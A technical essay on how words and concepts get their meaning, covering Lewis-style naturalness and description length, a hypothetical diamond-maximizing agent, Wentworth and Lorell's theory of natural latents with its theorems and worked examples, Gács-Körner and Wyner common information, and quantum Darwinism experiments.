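A full language needs more objects. If its obvious sentences could all be true in a world of exactly n things, the whole numbers below n are enough. One can define each predicate by listing the numbers it applies to, and the lists together contain a finite number of connectives, m. The number m is the same in every world where people accept the same obvious sentences, whatever matter is made of there.

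The length of the intended interpretation depends on what matter is made of. In a world just like ours from quarks upwards, except that its quarks consist of smaller particles, only the properties of those particles are perfectly natural, so the definitions of ordinary things are longer. With enough added layers, the intended interpretation needs more than m connectives and becomes longer than the one about numbers. Some third interpretation might be shorter still, but the shortest would not be a sensible one.

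The argument needs several conditions:

- The obvious sentences must be consistent and compatible with there being only finitely many things. A community that takes infinitely many numbers for granted doesn't qualify, so Williams imagines a more cautious one. If its language includes talk of what is possible, the community must also leave open whether there could have been more than some finite number of things, and finitely many possible worlds must be enough to interpret what it accepts.
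- Nothing except the truth of these sentences and the length of the interpretation can affect what words mean.
- Perfectly natural properties must exist only at the lowest level of physics, and it must be possible for the world to have any number of levels.
- The vocabulary of arithmetic must be perfectly natural, or have a finite definition in perfectly natural terms that is the same in every world.

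Williams adds that nobody knows which interpretation is shorter in the actual world, so our own world might be Pythagorean.

Measuring length in bits weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. Suppose each term appears three times in the definitions one level up. With every definition written out in full, ten extra levels multiply the length by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. But a program can define a quark once and reuse the definition, so each level adds only its own definition. The total can still grow without limit, but it would take far more levels to exceed m.

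An agent could face a similar problem without any extra levels, because the lists of numbers are in effect a lookup table. Suppose programmers give an agent 1,000 examples, half labelled "diamond" and half "not diamond" in no simple order. A program that stores these labels and answers "not diamond" for every later object takes little more than 1,000 bits. If the shortest program that detects diamond takes 5,000 bits, the agent chooses the table because it is shorter, and concludes that no future object is a diamond. More examples lengthen the table but not the detector, so the detector would become the shorter program after about 5,000 examples of this kind.

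### Changing the vocabulary

One reply is to count some high-level kinds as perfectly natural. Chemistry, biology and geology also have laws and causes, and their basic kinds involve real similarities. If being carbon or being a tiger is perfectly natural, its definition has minimal length, even if there are new levels below the quark. This blocks the argument for Pythagorean worlds, but Williams doubts that it goes far enough. We would still have to define shoes and string in the vocabulary of the sciences. If psychology and the study of meaning also count as sciences, reference itself might become a basic property, but Lewis wanted to explain reference in other terms.

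A variant treats "more natural than" as basic instead of measuring length. This makes it hard to compare whole interpretations. Suppose interpretations A, B and C assign different meanings to "rock", "tree" and "human". A could be more natural than B for two of the words, B more natural than C for two, and C more natural than A for two, so no interpretation is better than both of the others on most words. Lengths avoid this problem because one can add them up for each interpretation and compare the totals.

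Another option is to measure length in the speaker's own language. In English, "green" takes one word and grue takes a long phrase. Schwarz thinks such a measure might work for the limited purpose of settling the meaning of sentences too long and complicated for anyone to use. Williams shows that it runs into problems if it has to settle the meaning of every word. If French speakers apply "vert" to a range of colours slightly bluer than green, the rule would presumably still make "vert" mean green, because English has a word for green and none for the bluer range. The rule would also handle the language of people in a very different environment badly, since they could refer to things that English has no words for. English speakers can also use the single word "that" to pick out almost anything, including a swapped meaning.

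For an agent, both replies mean supplying a better list of basic terms. A designer could include a detector for carbon atoms, which would make diamond easy to define. But a basic term is useful only if it comes with a way to identify what it refers to in the physical model. Someone who could supply such a method for "happiness" or "friendship" would already have solved the problem for those words, and the length rule would only combine the results.

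### What else fixes meaning

Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, and Schwarz both deny that Lewis held the simple view. On their reading, Lewis defended global descriptivism only to answer Putnam on Putnam's own terms. In Lewis's actual theory, the meaning of a sentence depends on a convention to use it only when one believes a certain thing. What people believe depends on what would make sense of their behaviour, given their experience. Naturalness helps determine these beliefs, because it is more reasonable to conclude from the emeralds observed so far that all emeralds are green than that all are grue.

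On this theory, what listeners do rules out the interpretation about numbers. In Weatherson's example, O'Leary says "The beer is in the fridge" and Daniels, who wants a beer, walks to the fridge. The walk makes sense if the sentence is about beer, but not if it states a fact about numbers. The philosopher Michael Morreau objected that the walk might itself be a reply in some elaborate sign language. Weatherson answers with a more burdensome action. After New York's mayor announced an evacuation ahead of a hurricane, Weatherson left Lower Manhattan with an infant, which nobody would do just to make a remark about arithmetic.

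This is a good answer to the 2007 argument, which works only if nothing matters except true sentences and length. Williams grants that the argument doesn't directly apply to Lewis's theory of conventions, though he doesn't find it obvious that the theory can avoid a similar one. But the answer gives length a much smaller role. Weatherson also distinguishes the naturalness that matters in metaphysics from the kind that makes a property suitable for predictions. Colours are easy to generalise about but not close to basic physics. Being an electron is perfectly natural or nearly so, yet someone who didn't know this would have little reason to generalise from one electron to the rest. If that is right, the preference for green over grue need not come from the length of definitions in physics.

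### Comparing lengths across vocabularies

Drobňák (2021), in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, defends the length rule itself. Drobňák agrees that the interpretation about numbers fits the obvious sentences however many levels matter has, but argues that this doesn't show that its length is independent of physics. Naturalness is length in basic terms, so an interpretation that can't be defined in the basic terms of physics has no degree of naturalness and can't be ranked. Suppose it is defined in basic terms from mathematics instead, and takes 2,000 mathematical connectives where the intended interpretation takes 2,500 physical ones. The smaller number doesn't make it more natural, because the two lengths are in different units, like one high jump measured in inches and another in centimetres.

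The objection is fair against Lewis's measure, which doesn't specify how many physical connectives count as equal to one mathematical connective. But Henkin's theorem doesn't require numbers. One could use fundamental particles as the objects, which would put both interpretations in the vocabulary of physics, though one would then have to locate the particles. The objection also has little force against an agent that compares programs, because every programming language can express both arithmetic and physics, and the length of a program is measured in bits in either case.

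Even with a common unit, one must still choose a language. An agent's starting vocabulary consists of its programming language and the terms its world program uses to represent the world, and one can often write the same theory in different terms. Dorr and Hawthorne mention that Alfred Tarski built Euclidean geometry from "between" and "congruent", while Mario Pieri used only the relation of two points being equally far from a third. The two versions are equally accurate, but different things have short definitions in each.

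A change in the agent's physics could also alter which candidate has the shorter definition. Suppose the diamond maximizer adopts a deeper theory that adds 100 bits to the shortest definition of an atom. Every candidate defined in terms of atoms gets longer by about the same amount, so diamond keeps its advantage over the rule that counts graphite from some future date. But diamond's weight falls by a factor of about 10³⁰ relative to any candidate whose definition doesn't mention atoms, such as a lookup table or a quantity that the new theory treats as basic. The agent could therefore abandon diamond because of a discovery about what quarks are made of, even with the same training examples.

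## Natural latents: information shared across parts of the world

Categories can also be defined by the information that separate parts of the world have in common. A discovery about what quarks are made of can lengthen the definition of a diamond, but it need not change what can be inferred about one half of a diamond from the other half. John Wentworth and David Lorell's *Natural Latents* sets out a theory of this kind, with a mathematical test for categories that different learners could be expected to share. Part of their motivation is that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples. That is far too few to rule out every unintended meaning, so babies must have narrowed down the possible referents before they heard the word.

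### Mediation and redundancy

*A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* explains the test with a field of sunflowers and tulips. The sunflowers are yellow and more than 1.5 metres tall, and the tulips are red and less than a metre tall. Across the whole field, a plant's height predicts its colour. Within either species, height gives no further information about colour. Height or colour alone is also enough to identify the species. Species therefore captures all the information that height and colour share, and nothing else.

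In general, let X₁, …, Xₙ be parts of the world that an agent can observe, and let Λ (a capital lambda) be a latent variable in the agent's model. Λ satisfies mediation if the parts are independent given Λ:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ)

Λ satisfies redundancy if each part alone determines it, meaning there are functions f₁, …, fₙ with Λ = f₁(X₁) = … = fₙ(Xₙ). A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent over those parts.

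Real variables usually meet the conditions only approximately, so the theory measures errors in bits. For two parts, the mediation error is the conditional mutual information I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the average number of bits that learning X₁ would save someone who already knows Λ when recording X₂. For more parts, it is the average number of bits wasted by a code that treats the parts as independent given Λ. The redundancy error for a part Xⱼ is the conditional entropy H(Λ|Xⱼ), the average number of bits someone who knows Xⱼ needs to record Λ.

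Either condition is easy to meet without the other. A constant satisfies redundancy perfectly because its value is already known, but its mediation error is all the information that the parts share. A variable that contains both parts in full has no mediation error, but its redundancy errors are large because each part has details that can't be inferred from the other.

### What every mediator contains

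The central theorem is that if Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is redundant over the same parts, then Λ determines Λ′. Mediation means that information can get from X₁ to X₂ only through Λ. Redundancy means that the information in Λ′ is present in both X₁ and X₂. That information must have gone through Λ, so anyone who knows Λ can work out Λ′.

The approximate version follows the same route. Suppose someone knows Λ and wants to know Λ′. If they learned X₁, they would have at most ε₁ bits of uncertainty left, where ε₁ is the redundancy error for X₁. It remains to limit how much X₁ could teach them about Λ′. X₂ determines Λ′ except for ε₂ bits, so X₁ can teach them no more about Λ′ than it teaches them about X₂, plus ε₂. What X₁ teaches them about X₂ is just the mediation error. Adding these up gives

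H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂

A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because it is redundant and every other mediator therefore determines it. It is also the largest redundant variable, since as a mediator it determines all the others. Any two natural latents over the same parts therefore determine each other, so they carry the same information under different labels. If Bob sorts the plants in the field into "snarks" and "boojums" and draws the lines at slightly different heights and colours, nearly all of his snarks will still be Alice's tulips.

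Wentworth and Lorell expect many learning systems to converge on natural latents for two reasons. A system that predicts one part from another through a narrow channel benefits from transmitting the smallest mediator, and a system that must not depend on any single input benefits from tracking information that is redundant across inputs. These expectations are plausible, but the theorem covers only learners whose variables already meet its conditions.

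### Translation between agents

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but use different latent variables, each of which mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice can be certain that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, Bob's determines it because a natural latent is the smallest mediator. Conversely, suppose that any latent Bob might use determines hers. He could use X₁ itself, which trivially mediates between itself and X₂, so X₁ must determine her latent. By the same argument, X₂ must determine it too. Her latent is therefore redundant and, since it also mediates, natural. If her latent didn't have to mediate, she could choose a constant, which any latent determines but which carries no information.

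Bob could also stand for Alice after a scientific revolution. If the diamond maximizer's old category of diamond was natural over two parts of the world, then the variables of its new physics determine that category, provided the new physics makes the same predictions about those parts as the old physics and accounts for all the information they share. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this result to check which of their concepts will carry over to theories nobody has thought of yet.

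This answers part of the ontological crisis, but it concerns information and doesn't limit the length of the translation. If Bob's latent is a complete microscopic record of X₁, that record determines whether X₁ is a diamond, but a program that computes the answer from the record may have to be very long.

### Coins, gases and slow changes

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, here whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first median is nearly redundant, since the second batch will almost always have the same one. Someone who has seen only the second batch lacks an average of 0.058 bits of information about the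 first median.

A rough estimate gives nearly the same figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is uncertain only if the bias lies within 0.03 of one half. The probability of that is about 0.06, and in those cases up to one bit is missing.

With no mediation error and a redundancy error of at most 0.058 bits for each batch, the theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. But Carol computed the median from the first batch, so the redundancy error for that batch is zero. Counting the two batches' errors separately halves the bound to 0.058 bits, and the true value is about 0.041 bits.

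*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether such a low entropy means that some function gives the right value with high probability. It does when the variable has finitely many values. Someone who always guesses the most likely value is wrong with probability at most half the entropy in bits, so anyone who knows the bias can name Carol's median correctly at least 97 per cent of the time.

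The median is not a natural latent, because the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information and still share about 2.9 bits once the median is known. Carol could instead round the first batch's proportion of heads to the nearest tenth. That reduces the mediation error to about 0.9 bits, but the redundancy error rises to nearly half a bit, because the two batches more often fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Finer rounding reduces the mediation error and increases the redundancy error, and no spacing makes both small. Even a familiar quantity like a coin's bias can therefore be a rather poor natural latent over 2,000 flips.

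Temperature is a better example of a natural latent. If we divide a gas at equilibrium in a closed container into chunks that are small but still contain very many molecules, each chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and these estimates nearly agree. This satisfies the redundancy condition. Temperature should also come close to satisfying the mediation condition, because molecular motion is chaotic and chunks that are far enough apart should be almost independent once the temperature is fixed.

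The parts can also be states of the same system at different times. A Markov chain is a process whose next state depends only on its present state. If one component of the state almost certainly stays the same over T steps while the process thoroughly scrambles the rest, that component is an approximate natural latent between the starting state and the state T steps later. Stirred coffee keeps the same amount of milk but loses the pattern of the swirls. In a diamond, the thermal jiggling of the atoms soon bears no trace of how it began, while the arrangement of the lattice lasts. The features that make something a diamond are therefore good candidates for natural latents between its states this year and next.

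### The same conditions for strings

These definitions depend on an agent's probabilities and leave the length of a translation unspecified. A second version of the theory uses programs instead of probabilities, so it applies directly to description length.

Let x₁, …, xₙ be strings, each of which records one thing in full. Describe them with a common program Λ and a separate remainder φᵢ for each string, so that a fixed universal machine outputs xᵢ when given Λ and φᵢ. Writing |Λ| for the length of Λ, the two conditions are roughly:

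- Mediation: |Λ| + |φ₁| + … + |φₙ| ≤ K(x₁, …, xₙ) + ε. The common program and all the remainders together are close to the shortest description of the whole collection.
- Redundancy: |Λ| + |φᵢ| ≤ K(xᵢ) + ε for every i. The common program and one remainder are close to the shortest description of that string alone.

If two strings share information that Λ leaves out, that information appears in both remainders, which makes the description of the collection too long. If Λ contains information that x₁ lacks, those bits are unnecessary in a description of x₁ alone.

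For example, suppose two strings begin with the same 1,000 random bits, and each continues with 1,000 random bits of its own. Each string has a description length of about 2,000 bits, and the pair has a description length of about 3,000. If Λ is the shared beginning, describing Λ and then the rest takes 3,000 bits for the pair and 2,000 for either string, so both conditions hold. If Λ contains the whole pair, describing one string this way takes 3,000 bits, 1,000 too many. If Λ is empty, describing the pair takes 4,000 bits, because the shared beginning is described twice.

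The theorem carries over. If Λ satisfies mediation to within ε bits and Λ′ satisfies redundancy to within ε′ bits, then

K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x))

where x is the whole collection and O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of". When Λ and Λ′ are both natural latents, each has a short description given the other. Two agents that compress the same strings in this form therefore isolate the same shared part, and a short program converts one agent's version into the other's. Redundancy also implies that K(Λ|xᵢ) is small, so a program that has already found one instance needs few extra bits to recover the description of the type.

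The logarithm covers bookkeeping, such as marking where one string ends and the next begins. For a collection with a description length of a million bits, it is about 20 bits before multiplying by the constant. That is negligible if the shared part is 100,000 bits long, but it makes the bound uninformative if the shared part is only 20 bits long.

### Ordering a drink

A customer at a bar in a foreign country points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The bartender points at a picture on the menu to check, the customer nods, and the right drink arrives. Suppose both of them compress their observations as far as possible. The theorem is meant to explain why they sort drinks in the same way, even though neither has taught the other with thousands of labelled examples.

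Suppose the bar serves only shots of vodka. The customer and the bartender each find a natural latent over the shots they have both seen, and by the theorem, the two latents are nearly equivalent. The bartender makes a new drink by combining the information in this latent with new random detail. The customer's latent compresses the new drink as well as it did the old ones, so the drink is what the customer expected.

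With several kinds of drink, the customer and bartender must also agree on how to group them. Suppose that, of eight drinks, 1, 2, 5 and 7 have one natural latent, 3 and 4 have another, and 6 and 8 have a third, and that drinks from different groups share no information. Only one grouping is then possible, because two drinks belong together exactly when they share information. When the customer points at drink 7, the bartender knows which of the three natural latents to use.

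The argument assumes that the customer and bartender both already know everything that beer and wine have in common. In a real bar this is a lot, since both drinks are mostly water, come in glasses and obey the same physics. If the agents share this background knowledge, their programs can use it without getting longer. If they don't, every pair of drinks shares information and all eight fall into a single group, which has no natural latent because the beers share more with each other than with the wines. The grouping therefore depends on exactly what the two agents already know in common. They must also use the same machine, or else add the length of a translator between their machines to the errors.

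The example also starts with eight separate strings. In a model made of fields, we would first have to find the drinks and decide where each one ends, which was the hard part of locating a person or a star.

### Whether a latent exists, and which one

Many sets of parts have no natural latent. An exact one requires that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) be equal with probability 1 and that the parts be independent given that common value. If every combination of height and colour in the flower field had nonzero probability, the only exactly redundant variable would be a constant.

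Allowing errors doesn't always help. Two fair coins that agree 89 per cent of the time share half a bit of information. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), examine two simple latents that are available for any pair of variables. A constant has a mediation error of half a bit. A copy of the first coin mediates perfectly, but half a bit of uncertainty about the copy remains once the second coin is known. No deterministic latent does better for these coins, so the smallest total error equals the information they share.

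A natural latent can also fail to exist when similarities overlap. A child shares genes with each of two unrelated parents, but the parents share only what most people share. No single variable can capture both resemblances and be readable from all three genomes. A related theory called condensation handles such cases by giving different groups of parts their own latents. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* derives the uniqueness of natural latents from condensation's agreement theorem.

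Even worked examples of the string version are scarce. The two strings with a common beginning are one, but they are very artificial. A more general method would be to run a complicated program on several long random inputs and treat the program as the natural latent over the outputs. This works only if the whole program can be recovered from each output. Suppose the program is a table of 1,024 random entries and each input selects one of them. Each output contains only the selected entry, so redundancy fails badly. The method needs a further condition that is close to redundancy itself, so it doesn't show that natural latents are common.

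In other cases there are too many natural latents. All dogs share whatever makes them dogs, but three-legged grey dogs also share three legs and grey fur, so that subset has a different natural latent. If dogs differ in 20 yes-or-no traits, and a category can require, exclude or ignore each one, there are about 3.5 billion possible combinations. Most arbitrary selections of dogs have nothing extra in common, so their latent is just "dog" again, but the two conditions still don't determine which of the remaining latents an agent would learn. The grouping rule from the bar doesn't determine this either, because grey dogs share a lot with other dogs. A preference for short descriptions favours "dog" over "three-legged grey dog", but it equally favours "animal" over "dog".

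The most serious objection is that someone has to choose the parts, and that choice affects whether redundancy holds. If we treat 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias as 1,000 separate parts, redundancy fails because a single roll gives very little information about the bias. A weaker form of redundancy holds, since any 999 of the rolls approximately determine the bias, but its error bound grows with the number of parts. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as the other.

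That is sensible advice for a die, but the same freedom also allows gerrymandered objects. One part could be the desk and the Eiffel Tower today, and the other the same desk and tower tomorrow. A list of the lasting features of both objects mediates between these parts and is redundant over them, so it is a natural latent. Anyone who objects to the pairing has to object to the choice of parts, which the theory takes as given. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* similarly concedes that a latent is natural only relative to a particular set of observations, since painting all the tulips blue would change the natural way to describe the field.

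### When predictions only nearly agree

The translation theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but it requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), also by Wentworth and Lorell, shows that this requirement matters. A channel takes a million random bits as input and outputs a million bits. If the channel works, the output equals the input and the natural latent is the whole million-bit message. If it is broken, the output is independent of the input and the natural latent is empty.

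Now suppose one agent is almost certain that the channel works and another is almost certain that it is broken, each giving the alternative a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The distance between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, by the same measure as the mediation error. Each agent's corresponding latent is natural to within about a billionth of a bit, yet one contains a million bits and the other none, a difference far larger than the distance between the predictions. Enlarging the channel can make this difference grow exponentially relative to that distance.

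Several commenters on the post think this is reasonable. A short paper showing which of two theories of the brain is right might change every concept a neuroscientist uses, and the agents in the example do seem to hold radically different beliefs, since each gives the other's view a probability of about one in a quadrillion. But this means a small distance of this kind doesn't guarantee shared concepts, and a human and a machine will never have identical predictions.

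Wentworth and Lorell found a partial fix. An agent can build a latent by resampling each part, drawing a new value from that part's probabilities given the other parts. In the example, the two agents' resampled latents still differ by about a million bits of content, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of a latent implies about the channel. The result extends to other distributions, but the bound gets worse as the number of parts increases.

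### Random noise in a latent

Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work used a weaker redundancy condition, which requires only that each part add little information about Λ once the other is known, that is, that I(Λ;X₁|X₂) and I(Λ;X₂|X₁) are small. Latents that meet this condition are called stochastic, and those that each part determines are called deterministic. A variable that combines "sunflower" or "tulip" with the result of an independent coin toss still meets the weaker condition. Two stochastic natural latents can therefore contain different noise, in which case neither determines the other.

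A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gives a less artificial case. Suppose a room's temperature affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether a person has goosebumps. Someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin, but still doesn't know the exact temperature. A deterministic latent would record only whether the temperature is above or below the fogging point, which works as long as goosebumps begin at about the same temperature.

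Stochastic latents are easier to find in data, because one can search for three variables that each make the other two independent. It would therefore help to know that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one that is nearly as good also exists. The exact case is easy to prove, since one can discard the noise and keep the label. *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025) offered a reward for a proof of the approximate case. Wentworth and Lorell published one themselves in August 2025, but Harwood and Gillen found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours of work. One step replaced a latent with a resampled version, which could increase the error without limit.

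Lorell published a valid proof a year later, in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*. He wrote it with the help of language models, and the proof checker Lean verified it. For any two variables X and Y with finitely many values, and any latent V, there is a deterministic latent Γ such that

H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) + I(X;Y|Γ) ≤ C × [I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X) + I(X;Y|V)]

The constant C is the same for all distributions. Lorell's proof gave 1,771, and later improvements lowered this to 698 and then 96. C can't be lower than about 1.948. Harwood and Gillen had found no cases with a ratio above about 1.82 in a numerical search for bad ones, so the true constant may be close to 2. A commenter has also proved versions for any number of parts, with bounds that depend on that number.

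The smaller the constant, the more useful the result. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, a constant of 96 guarantees only that some deterministic latent has a total error below 0.96 bits, which is no help if the category is a simple yes or no. A constant of 2 would guarantee a total error below 0.02 bits. Carol's coin is encouraging because rounding its bias to the nearest tenth raises the total error only from about one bit to about 1.4. The unrounded bias, which is a stochastic latent, has an error of about one bit because each batch adds half a bit to what the other reveals about the bias.

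The theorem limits only the sum of the three errors. Lorell's readers hoped for a version in which the deterministic latent mediates at least as well as the stochastic one and has redundancy errors at most a fixed multiple of the stochastic one's. A counterexample by the language model Claude Opus 5 rules this out. It uses the two coins that agree 89 per cent of the time, and a latent that copies the first coin with a probability of 1 per cent and is otherwise blank. This latent removes 1 per cent of the mediation error and has a redundancy error of 0.005 bits. A deterministic latent can't copy the coin only occasionally. A constant mediates slightly worse than the stochastic latent, and any other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least half a bit, 100 times as much. The ratio grows without limit as the copying becomes rarer.

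## Other tests for what counts as an object

Mediation and redundancy have separate histories in information theory. In 1973, Peter Gács and János Körner measured what two correlated variables have in common by counting only the information that each variable determines by itself. Two years later, Aaron Wyner measured how much information is needed to account for the whole correlation. Physicists and philosophers have since proposed other tests for objects and objective facts, each of which leaves a different part of the problem unsolved.

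### What two variables have in common

The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average number of bits that learning X saves someone who has to record Y. It is the same in both directions, and it is zero only when the variables are independent. But it is only a number, and doesn't identify what the variables share. Yu and Tan (2022), in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, imagine one set of pictures of aeroplanes against a blue sky and another of unicorns against a blue sky. The two sets have the sky in common, and ideally a theory would identify the sky as well as give the number of bits.

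Gács and Körner look for the highest-entropy variable W that X and Y each determine, so that W = f(X) = g(Y). The entropy of W is the common information of X and Y, C_GK. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) illustrates it with two traffic systems from different manufacturers that label everything passing through a junction. One system has a single label for cars, while the other distinguishes sedans from SUVs. The finest labelling that both can supply is "light vehicle", "heavy vehicle" and "person".

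Wyner instead considers every W that makes X and Y conditionally independent, and defines their common information, C_W, as the least information, I(X,Y;W), that any such W carries about the pair. For example, when two microphones record the same speaker, neither recording determines the voice exactly, because each contains its own noise, but the voice explains everything the recordings share.

So Gács and Körner demand exact redundancy, and Wyner demands exact mediation. The three quantities always come in the same order:

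C_GK ≤ I(X;Y) ≤ C_W

Suppose A, B and C are three fair coin tosses, X records A and B, and Y records A and C. Each variable determines A, and the two are independent once A is known, so all three quantities equal 1 bit.

Now let X be a fair coin toss and Y a copy of it that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. All four combinations of values occur, so any label that distinguishes heads from tails in X will sometimes disagree with the label worked out from Y. C_GK is therefore zero. The mutual information is 1 − h(0.1), or 0.531 bits, where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Wyner's best W is a third bit, from which X and Y each differ independently with some probability a. X and Y disagree when exactly one of them differs from W, so 2a(1 − a) must equal 0.1, which makes a about 0.053. The common information is then 1 + h(0.1) − 2h(a), or 0.873 bits. Even someone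 who sees both X and Y can't be certain of W, because when both are 0, W is 1 about one time in 320.

Explicit formulas for C_W are rare, but *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019) also gives one for two measurements with a joint Gaussian distribution. The last row of the table below applies it to a correlation of 0.99.

| Pair | C_GK | Mutual information | C_W |
|---|---|---|---|
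| One shared bit plus private bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two bits that differ 10 per cent of the time | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| Two measurements with a correlation of 0.99 | 0 | 2.83 | 3.82 |

An exact natural latent has to satisfy both demands at once. Karakasis and Saad report that some variable does so exactly when both kinds of common information equal the mutual information. In that case, X consists of a common part V and a private part, Y consists of V and another private part, and the private parts are independent given V.

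When C_GK, the mutual information and C_W differ, the gaps between them measure the errors of an approximate natural latent. If X and Y each determine W, then I(X;Y) = H(W) + I(X;Y|W), so the gap between C_GK and the mutual information is the smallest mediation error an exactly redundant variable can have. By a similar calculation, the gap between the mutual information and C_W is the smallest total redundancy error an exact mediator can have, where redundancy is defined in the weaker form that allows random noise in the latent. For the two bits that differ 10 per cent of the time, these errors are 0.531 and 0.342 bits.

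C_GK is too fragile to be a practical test. If the copy is wrong one time in a million instead of one in ten, the other two quantities are above 0.9999 bits, but C_GK is still zero. Yu and Tan note that C_GK is zero for most sources that aren't specially constructed. Karakasis and Saad describe a fix by Salamatian and colleagues, which lets f(X) be uncertain given Y as long as H(f(X)|Y) stays below a chosen limit. H(f(X)|Y) is also the redundancy error of a natural latent, and a limit of 0.00003 bits recovers the whole shared bit from the nearly perfect copy.

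Wyner's quantity, C_W, also applies to a communication problem. A sender has to transmit X to one receiver and Y to another, using a common channel that both receive and a private channel to each. Over a long series of pairs, C_W is the smallest number of bits per pair that the sender can put on the common channel while keeping the total across all three channels to a minimum. For the bits that differ 10 per cent of the time, the common channel carries 0.873 bits per pair and each private channel carries 0.298, which gives the minimum total of 1.469. But each receiver gets 1.171 bits to learn a single bit, so some of what arrives on the common channel is of no use to that receiver.

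With three or more variables, the two definitions diverge further. Suppose X₁ contains the independent random bits U and V, X₂ contains V and T, and X₃ contains T and U. Each pair shares one bit, but no bit is common to all three, so C_GK is zero. C_W is 3 bits, because a mediator has to include every bit that any two variables share. Adding variables never increases C_GK and never reduces C_W. Neither number indicates which variables share which bits, and both definitions take the division of the world into variables as given.

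### Copies in the environment

Physicists have used a redundancy test to study why some facts about quantum systems are public. People mostly learn about things from light that has bounced off them. *Observation of Quantum Darwinism and the Origin of Classicality with Superconducting Circuits* (Zhu, Salice and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two people photographing a tree, whose cameras absorb different photons but whose photographs agree about where the tree is. Wojciech Zurek's theory of quantum Darwinism holds that a state is objective when many small fragments of the environment each carry nearly all the information about it. Many observers can then discover the state independently without disturbing it.

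Only some states leave copies of this kind. A quantum system can be in a superposition of several states, but contact with the environment destroys most superpositions and leaves stable states called pointer states. *Decoherence challenges in Nanoscience* (2025) explains the theory's name by comparing pointer states to the fittest organisms. Pointer states survive contact with the environment, and the copies of their information that spread through it are their descendants.

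The usual test plots the mutual information between the system S and a fragment F of the environment against the size of the fragment. The formula is the ordinary one, I(S:F) = H(S) + H(F) − H(S,F), but with quantum entropies. *Redundant Records of the Past* (2026) illustrates this with five qubits, which are quantum systems with two basic states, 0 and 1. One qubit is the system, and it flips each of the other four if it is in state 1. If it starts in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, any one of the four then shares 1 bit with it, which is all there is to learn about whether it is 0 or 1. Adding a second or third qubit to the fragment adds no information, so the curve stays flat at 1 bit, in a stretch called the plateau.

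The curve rises to 2 bits only when the fragment contains all four environment qubits. The state of the five qubits together is completely known, so H(S,F) falls to zero. The extra bit comes from quantum correlations that an observer cannot access without the whole environment.

The redundancy count measures how many separate copies of the information there are. It equals N/m, where N is the size of the environment and m is the size of the smallest fragment that carries a fraction 1 − δ of the information, for a chosen tolerable loss δ. *Quantum Darwinism through apparatus-mediated environmental recording* (2026) calculates it for 20 environment qubits and a loss of 10 per cent. If each qubit holds a perfect record, m is 1 and the count is 20.

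Imperfect records lower the count. Suppose the state of an environment qubit when the system is 0 has an overlap of 0.71 with its state when the system is 1. An overlap of 0 would mean the two states are perfectly distinguishable, and an overlap of 1 would mean they are identical. Overlaps multiply, so two qubits together have an overlap of 0.5 and three have 0.35. If the system is equally likely to be 0 or 1, two qubits carry 0.81 bits and three carry 0.91. Passing the 90 per cent threshold therefore takes three qubits, and the count is 20/3, or about 6.7.

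A plateau doesn't quite establish that observers can read the records, because the mutual information may include quantum discord, which is correlation that no measurement on the fragment reveals. A stricter condition, spectrum broadcast structure, avoids this problem. *Environment Alignment and Redundant Record Formation in Imperfect-CNOT Quantum Darwinism* (2026) explains that it requires separate fragments to carry distinguishable records of the same value and to be independent once that value is known. These two requirements are redundancy and mediation, with the fragments as the parts, so a value recorded this way is a natural latent over the fragments.

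Zhu and colleagues tested the theory on a superconducting processor. In their largest run, two qubits served as the system and ten as the environment. They prepared the system in an equal superposition of "both 0" and "both 1", then used a gate with random settings to couple it to each environment qubit, which made the records imperfect. They measured the environment and sorted the system's states by the results. As they enlarged the environment from 2 qubits to 6 and then 10, these states clustered more tightly around the two pointer states. A numerical calculation for the ten-qubit environment, averaged over ten random choices of gates, gave a plateau at about 1 bit, with almost no discord.

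The team measured the mutual information itself in a separate run with nine qubits: one for the system, four for the environment and four that disturbed the environment. The two runs are good evidence that the mechanism works in real hardware, but weaker evidence about how common it is. The team chose gates that copy the system's state, and in the larger run the environment qubits didn't interact with one another. Photons hardly interact with one another either, so light preserves its records well, but air molecules collide constantly, which scrambles their records.

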